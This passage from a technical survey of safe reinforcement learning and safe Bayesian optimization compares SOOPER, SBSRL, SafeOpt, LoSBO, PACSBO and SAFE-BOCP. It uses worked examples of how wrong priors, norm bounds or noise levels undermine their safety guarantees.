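SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car. Wendl and colleagues trained each prior policy on altered dynamics, then let the learner continue on the true ones. They ran every task five times and estimated costs from batches of 128 trajectories. On each task, SOOPER matched or beat every other method that stayed within the limit. It also stayed within the limit on a version of the cart task in which the learner saw only $64\times64$ greyscale images.

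Another test of SOOPER used a navigation task with the goal's radius halved, which made the goal harder to find. A hand-written fallback that braked the robot was also safe, but learning was slower than with SOOPER's prior policy. Learners that started from scratch failed to converge within 200 episodes. A good fallback policy therefore helps the learner find reward as well as keeping it safe.

When simulated episodes ended at the switch, the learner needed the prior policy less and less as training went on. Without this feature, the learned policy kept incurring high costs on the cart and race-car tasks, because nothing in its training discouraged it from triggering the switch.

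The theory assumes Gaussian noise added to the next state. Wendl and colleagues also tested SOOPER with uniform noise of up to ±0.25 added to actions that range from $-1$ to 1. It stayed within the limit, even though its prior policies were trained without this noise.

On a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, SOOPER earned roughly twice the reward of its prior policy, which came from a simulator, and kept to the limit throughout. These results are averaged over five runs. In a second test, the prior policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving, and SOOPER again improved on it without exceeding the limit.

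### What the learner must know at the start

All three methods need a known-safe starting point, but they define it differently.

| | ActSafe | SBSRL | SOOPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe start | A set of policies within the limit | Some policy within the limit, with a margin, for every function in the initial band | One given policy within the limit for every model in the initial set |
| Test during learning | Worst plausible model | All sampled models | Cost so far plus pessimistic cost of the prior policy |
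| Reward guarantee | Nearly optimal after exploration | Nearly optimal when it stops | Cumulative regret |

SBSRL's requirement is stricter than it looks because the initial band contains every function within $B\sqrt{k(z,z)}$ of the prior mean, however jagged. With $B = 2$ and a prior standard deviation of 1, each coordinate of the next state could be off by 2 at every step, in any pattern, and the policy must still be safe. The learner isn't given this policy, but it knows the band and the costs, so it could in principle work it out before the first episode.

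A good prior mean is therefore important. If a simulator or earlier data already predict the dynamics well, $B$ can be small, which makes a safe starting policy easier to find and reduces the number of samples needed.

SOOPER also requires that, from every state, the prior policy's cost be no higher than the best permitted policy's. The regret proof needs this condition because without it the test could keep interrupting the best policy even after the learner knew the dynamics perfectly. Safety doesn't depend on it, because if the prior policy performs badly from some state, its pessimistic cost there is high, and the test is less likely to let the learner go near that state.

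Each method's Gaussian process guarantee also requires a valid $B$, a suitable kernel and the right noise level. Too small a $B$ voids the safety guarantee, as too small an $S$ does in Safe-LTS. SBSRL also uses $B$ to set the number of samples, so a $B$ that is too small reduces that number.

### What the neural-network versions lose

The time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. For larger problems, SBSRL and SOOPER use an ensemble, a small group of neural networks trained to predict the next state. Where the networks disagree, the learner treats the dynamics as uncertain.

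For SBSRL this removes the central step of the proof. No theorem guarantees that any network in the ensemble is close to the true model, and networks trained on the same data can share an error. Vignola and colleagues call this version a heuristic that "does not inherit the GP theorems". They used five networks in all their experiments, whereas the sample formula gives about $5\times10^{15}$ models for a race car with seven state coordinates, even with the generous exponent of 3.

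In principle, SOOPER's neural version keeps more of its guarantee than SBSRL's does. Its safety theorem applies to any model with calibrated uncertainty, meaning that the true dynamics stay within the stated band. An ensemble could satisfy this, but Wendl and colleagues don't prove that theirs does. The pessimistic cost $Q$ also comes from a trained network, so an error in it could delay the switch to the fallback policy. The neural versions of both methods also learn the costs and rewards. Wendl and colleagues extend their theory to unknown costs, provided the costs satisfy a separate norm bound.

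The hardware test of SBSRL used a similar race car. The learner started with 25,000 real measurements collected by a safe but mediocre policy, then drove for 75 episodes in each of three runs. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a limit of 15 that allowed light contact with the tyres. SBSRL improved on the starting policy and stayed within the limit. A version that applied the constraint only to the ensemble's average prediction had higher costs during training.

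Vignola and colleagues also compared SBSRL with SOOPER on five simulated tasks, with 25 runs per task. SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and earned more reward than the safe baselines. In a separate test on the cart, an ensemble of five networks was enough to keep the learner safe. With larger ensembles, the learner stayed further below the limit but earned slightly less reward.

These networks need data before they can make useful predictions, so someone has to collect the first measurements safely by other means. In the simulated SBSRL tests, the policy that collected them was allowed to be unsafe. The neural version of ActSafe likewise began with 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total data, in which violations carried no penalty. The ActSafe paper compares this phase to practising under supervision. On a real machine, it would need a human supervisor, a simulator or an existing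 safe controller.

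## When the prior or the assumed bounds are wrong

Suppose an action's true cost is 0.7 and the limit is 0.5. The designer believes that the cost is close to 0.2, and uses a Gaussian prior with mean $m_0 = 0.2$ and standard deviation $s_0 = 0.05$. Each play gives one cost measurement with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$. After $n$ measurements with average $\bar c_n$, the posterior mean and standard deviation are

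$$m_n = \frac{k\,m_0 + n\,\bar c_n}{k+n}, \qquad s_n = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k+n}}, \qquad k = \frac{\sigma^2}{s_0^2}.$$

Here $k$ is 100, so the prior has as much weight as 100 measurements. The learner may play the action if the 95% upper credible bound, $m_n + 1.645\,s_n$, is at most 0.5. The table assumes the measurements average 0.7.

| Plays | Posterior mean | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.282 |
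| 10 | 0.245 | 0.324 |
| 50 | 0.367 | 0.434 |
| 93 | 0.441 | 0.500 |

The bound exceeds the limit only after about 93 plays, each 0.2 over the limit. With a prior standard deviation of 0.025, it would take about 480 plays.

The data contradict the prior much sooner than that. If the prior were right, an average of 0.7 over ten measurements would be three standard deviations from the expected value, which happens about once in 400 times. A separate check could therefore detect the conflict after ten plays, but the update formula doesn't include one. The width $s_n$ depends only on the number of measurements, so it shrinks even while the data contradict the prior.

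With a prior standard deviation of 1, the upper bound starts at about 1.8, so the learner never certifies the action at the start. Like the overdose limit for separate arms, this prior also excludes untried safe actions, even though eight typical measurements would be enough to certify one with a true cost of 0.2.

### Errors that more data do not remove

In this example the data eventually outweigh the prior, because a Gaussian prior rules out no cost. If the designer instead rules out costs above 0.4, the posterior concentrates just below 0.4, and the learner plays the action forever, exceeding the limit by 0.2 each time. Safe PSRL has a related weakness, since its guarantee covers only models that the prior allows.

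More data also won't correct a wrong noise level if the learner never re-estimates it. If the designer enters a noise standard deviation of 0.25 when the true value is 0.5, a 95% upper bound based on the sample average is too low about 21% of the time, regardless of the number of measurements.

When the unknown is a function, a prior can produce misleading credible sets however much data the learner collects, even if it excludes nothing relevant. *Frequentist Coverage of Adaptive Nonparametric Bayesian Credible Sets* (Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2015) reviews earlier work on a standard model in which the learner observes a function through noise. If the prior favours functions smoother than the true one, the probability that a 95% credible set contains the true function can fall to zero as data accumulate. A prior that favours rougher functions usually gives credible sets that do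 contain the true function, but the estimate is less accurate.

### SafeOpt with the wrong norm bound

SBSRL, SOOPER and SafeOpt all get their confidence bands from a bound $B$ on the RKHS norm of the unknown function. SafeOpt, a widely used 2015 algorithm for tuning machines and medical devices, searches for the input that maximizes an unknown function $f$, but may try only inputs that meet a performance floor, $f(x) \ge h$.

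SafeOpt starts from a set of known-safe inputs and extends it with

$$S_t = \bigcup_{x\in S_{t-1}} \{x' : \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h\}, \qquad \ell_t(x) = \mu_t(x) - \beta_t\sigma_t(x).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the lower edge of the confidence band, $d$ measures distance, and $L$ is a Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which $f$ can change. If the floor is 0, the lower edge at a safe input is 0.6 and $L = 2$, then every input within 0.3 of that input is also safe. As before, $\beta_t$ is $B$ plus a term for noise.

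Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation they know of skips this calculation and sets $\beta_t$ to a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. They tested the effects of a constant $\beta_t$ and of a wrong $B$ on 100 random functions with a true norm of 10. Each setting had 10,000 runs per function, with 20 measurements per run and a permitted failure probability of 1%.

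| Setting | Runs with violations, average | Runs with violations, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 2$ | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| $B = 2.5$ | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| $B = 10$ (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| $B = 20$ | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Performance is how far the learner's final choice gets from the floor to the function's maximum.

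With $B = 2.5$, the average violation rate is below the permitted 1%. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and on the worst one, 1,338 of 10,000 runs violated the constraint.

A correct $B$ isn't enough if the kernel is wrong. In another test, Fiedler and colleagues assumed that the function varied over distances four times as long as it really did, which in effect made the norm bound too low. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, but only 943 of 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function. The worst function can't have a lower rate than the average, so one of the two figures must be a mistake.

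### Why a very large bound does not help

The obvious precaution is to choose a $B$ that is certainly high enough, but a larger $B$ also keeps more runs from getting started. In the last two rows of the table, almost a third of runs never got started even with the correct bound, and doubling it raised that to more than two thirds.

Suppose a known-safe input is 0.3 above the floor, and the step to the next input uses up 0.1 of that margin. The learner can take the step once the band's lower edge is within 0.2 of the true value. If the noise standard deviation is 0.1 and the noise term adds 4 to $\beta$, this takes about 11 measurements of the same input with $B = 2.5$, 49 with $B = 10$ and 144 with $B = 20$. With 20 measurements in total, the learner could take the step only with $B = 2.5$, the invalid bound.

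It is also hard to know when a bound on the RKHS norm is "certainly high enough." Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways to express the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number. Most require exact function values or give lower bounds, whereas safety requires an upper bound.

### A bound on the slope instead

Their alternative, LoSBO, keeps the Gaussian process for choosing what to try and removes it from the safety test. It adds an input $x$ to the safe set if

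$$y_{t-1} - E - L\,d(x_{t-1},x) \ge h ,$$

where $y_{t-1}$ is the last measurement and $E$ is the largest possible measurement error. With a floor of 0, a measurement of 0.8, $E = 0.1$ and $L = 2$, everything within 0.35 is safe. The proof takes one line, and the result holds with certainty. The designer can also tune $\beta_t$ freely, because it no longer affects safety.

On the same functions, LoSBO had no violations, failed to get started in 0.018% of runs and reached 90.9% of the maximum. It did better than SafeOpt did with the correct norm bound, partly because it explored with $\beta = 2$, which would have been unsafe in SafeOpt. SafeOpt's proof that the learner eventually finds the best reachable input does not apply to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO gets stuck on some unusual functions, though they did not encounter one.

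LoSBO now depends on $L$ and $E$. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest that $L$ could come from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. $L$ is easier to discuss with an engineer than an RKHS norm, but it can be just as wrong. If the true slope in the example were 4, the function's value at an input 0.35 away could be well below the floor. Their experiments don't test this, because they calculated $L$ from the true function and added 10%. Gaussian noise, which much of this literature assumes, has no largest error $E$.

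Some systems also have no useful slope bound. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, give the example of a system that multiplies its state by $a$ at each step. At $a = 0.9999$ the state decays slowly, and at $a = 1.0001$ it grows without limit. An $L$ large enough to cover this change would hardly let the safe set grow anywhere.

### Estimating the norm from data

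The other approach keeps the norm bound and tries to learn it. The fitted function's norm tends to be lower than the true function's, because the fit has not yet captured all of the true function's variation, so using the fitted norm directly as the bound would be unsafe.

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates thousands of random functions that agree with the measurements so far and behave arbitrarily elsewhere. It averages their norms and adds a margin for sampling error. In examples with a true norm of 1, the required bound was 5.71 after five measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The estimate is an upper bound with high probability if the random functions have at least as large a norm, on average, as the true function. The designer controls their norms through the range of the random coefficients, and Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that too small a range can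 break this assumption. They prove a guarantee for the norm estimate but not for the safety of the whole algorithm.

The 2025 version does prove safety. It sorts the norms of 1,000 random functions and, with the paper's settings, uses roughly the 92nd percentile as the bound. It also estimates separate norms for small regions around the measurements, where the function may be smoother than overall. The proof now assumes that the true norm behaves like another independent draw from the same distribution as the random norms. As Tokmak and colleagues admit, this amounts to a prior on the function, so the designer chooses a distribution instead of guessing a number.

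The guarantee is also weaker than SafeOpt's. With the same settings and 99% confidence in the sampling, a run is safe with probability at least $0.9 \times 0.99$, or about 89%.

In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low for two of them. Those functions were generated in much the same way as the random ones, so the assumption was likely to be roughly true. In another example, with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt broke the constraint with $B = 1$ and failed to find the maximum in time with $B = 25$. The new algorithm found the maximum without breaking the constraint. It also tuned a real pendulum over 30 trials without a failure.

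Choosing the prior's smoothness from the data, a common practice, can make the credible set too small. Szabó and colleagues constructed true functions for which this happens, which they call "inconvenient truths". Such a function looks smooth at every scale the data can resolve but is rough at finer scales. The method therefore overestimates the function's smoothness, and at certain sample sizes the chance that the credible set covers the truth goes to zero.

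These functions are rare in several senses, and suitably enlarged credible sets do work if one assumes the true function is not one of them. But the data don't show whether this assumption holds either. The problem is probably worse in safe exploration, because the learner avoids the regions where the function may change abruptly.

### Conformal prediction: allowing some violations

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, drop all assumptions about the function's shape. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, adjusts $\beta_t$ by feedback. It keeps a running score, which rises after each violation and falls a little after each safe trial:

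$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha').$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, $\eta$ is a step size and $\alpha'$ is slightly below the permitted violation rate $\alpha$. $\beta_t$ increases with the score. Once the score reaches 1, $\beta_t$ is infinite and the learner may use only its known-safe inputs.

With 100 trials, a permitted rate of unsafe trials of 10%, $\eta = 2$ and a starting score of 0, $\alpha'$ is 0.086. The first trial has $\beta = 0$, which means no caution. If that trial is unsafe, the score jumps to 1.83, and the learner must use known-safe inputs for five trials. It then resumes with $\beta$ at about 2.2. At most ten of the 100 trials can be unsafe, whatever the function is.

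That guarantee is real, but its enforcement is soft because the learner becomes cautious only after harm has occurred. The rule also counts violations without regard to their size, so a run that crashes ten robots would satisfy it. The rule still needs a known-safe starting set and, when the safety measurements are noisy, a known bound on the noise's tail.

| Method | What the designer must get right, besides a safe start | Guarantee |
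|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | Norm bound, kernel, slope bound, noise level | No violations, with high probability |
| LoSBO | Slope bound, largest measurement error | No violations |
| PACSBO | Average norm of the random functions, noise level | Valid norm estimate, with high probability |
| Tokmak and colleagues' 2025 method | Distribution of the random norms, noise level | No violations, with a somewhat lower probability |
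| SAFE-BOCP | Noise tail, if measurements are noisy | Limited share of violations |

### A wrong reward prior

None of these repairs addresses the reward model, where a mistake has different consequences. Suppose the prior from the first example, $0.2 \pm 0.05$, is used for the reward of a new action. The action's true reward is 0.7, and the alternative is known to give 0.5. Thompson sampling tries the new action only when its sampled reward exceeds 0.5, which is six standard deviations above the prior mean and happens about once in a billion rounds. The learner loses 0.2 per round and almost never gets the data that would correct the prior.

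An overly optimistic prior gets corrected because the learner keeps playing the action and observing its reward. If the prior is $0.7 \pm 0.05$ and the true reward is 0.2, the learner plays the action constantly, and the posterior mean falls to 0.5 after about 67 plays. The total loss by then is about 20.

If the true model is outside the prior's support, the loss can continue forever. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, work out every possible long-run outcome for the smallest interesting case, with two actions and two candidate models, neither of which need be right. Let $g_i$ be the true mean reward of action $i$, and let $\nu_i$ and $\gamma_i$ be the two models' predictions. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, each play of action $i$ shifts the log-odds in favour of model $\nu$ by

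$$\Delta_i = (\nu_i-\gamma_i)\left(g_i - \frac{\nu_i+\gamma_i}{2}\right)$$

on average. This is positive when $\nu$'s prediction is closer to the truth. If both models recommend the same action, the learner plays it forever, right or wrong. Otherwise there are three main regimes, illustrated here with model $\nu$ recommending action 1 and model $\gamma$ action 2.

| Regime | True rewards | Model $\nu$ predicts | Model $\gamma$ predicts | Long-run behaviour |
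|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | 1.0, 0.5 | 1.0, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.5 | Settles on either model |
| Self-defeating | 0.5, 0.4 | 1.0, 0.2 | 0.2, 1.0 | Keeps switching |
| Uniform dominance | 1.0, 0.9 | 2.0, 0.0 | 0.8, 0.95 | Settles on model $\gamma$ |

In the self-confirming example, each model is exactly right about the action it recommends and wrong about the other. If early results happen to favour $\gamma$, the learner plays action 2, the results match $\gamma$'s prediction, and its belief in $\gamma$ approaches certainty. It then loses 0.5 per round forever. Dai and colleagues prove that both endings have positive probability. Which one occurs depends on the prior and the first few results.

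In the self-defeating example, action 1 yields less reward than $\nu$ predicts, which shifts the belief towards $\gamma$, and action 2 yields less than $\gamma$ predicts, which shifts it back towards $\nu$. The belief never converges. In the long run the two shifts must cancel, so with $\Delta_1 = -0.08$ and $\Delta_2 = 0.16$ the learner plays action 1 two thirds of the time. Its average regret stays at 0.033 per round.

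Under uniform dominance, one model fits better whichever action the learner plays, and the learner's belief converges to that model. Average regret is then zero only if the better action is also optimal under that model, although Dai and colleagues list it as zero for this regime. In the example, the worse action is optimal under the model, and the learner loses 0.1 per round.

They apply the classification to a firm that is unsure how strong demand is and also misjudges how strongly customers react to price. If the firm overestimates the reaction, it settles permanently on one price. If it underestimates the reaction, it may switch between a high and a low price forever, even though demand never changes. They expect that, with many candidate models, the belief will settle on one model, or a small group, more often than it will keep moving among all of them.

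In an earlier working paper also titled *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai (2025) simulated learners that assumed a quadratic reward curve. In one case the true curve was quadratic except for a sudden drop around its peak, where the model leads the learner to act. Over 20,000 rounds the parameter estimates didn't settle on a single value, and regret per round levelled off at a constant.

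A slightly wrong reward model does less damage. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) replaces the prior with a generative model trained on earlier, similar tasks. The model's quality affects the regret bound only through its prediction error on such tasks, which a designer can measure before deployment. The bound averages over tasks and covers only reward, so it doesn't limit the harm from a wrong model of side effects.

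### Which errors the data correct, and when

A learner collects data mostly on actions it already estimates to be rewarding and safe. Its chance of discovering a mistake therefore depends on whether it has overestimated or underestimated an action's reward or safety.

| Error | Do the learner's own data correct it? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward prior too high | Yes | Some lost reward |
| Reward prior too low | Very slowly, if at all | Lost reward, possibly forever |
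| Cost prior too low | Yes, if it allows the true cost | Violations until then |
| Cost prior too high | Not under hard enforcement | Safe actions stay unused |
| Norm bound or noise level too low | No, unless the learner re-estimates it | No valid safety guarantee |
| True reward outside the prior's support | No | Lost reward, possibly forever |
| True cost outside the prior's support | No | Possibly endless violations |

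Reward errors are harmless to safety only if the algorithm estimates reward and cost separately. Safe-LTS does, so a badly wrong reward prior can make it useless but not unsafe. PSConRL and Safe PSRL draw one model of the transitions and use it for both reward and cost, so an error in that model can reduce the reward and also break the cost limit.

The learner can correct the cost errors only after harm, because it has to incur a high cost to measure it. Gradual exploration reduces the damage. If the action in the first example were a dose, with cost proportional to its size, a learner that raised it by one percentage point at a time would first exceed the limit by less than 0.01, compared with 0.2 for an all-or-nothing operation. But such a small excess is hard to detect. With noise of 0.5, it takes nearly 7,000 measurements at the same dose to distinguish an excess of 0.01 from zero.
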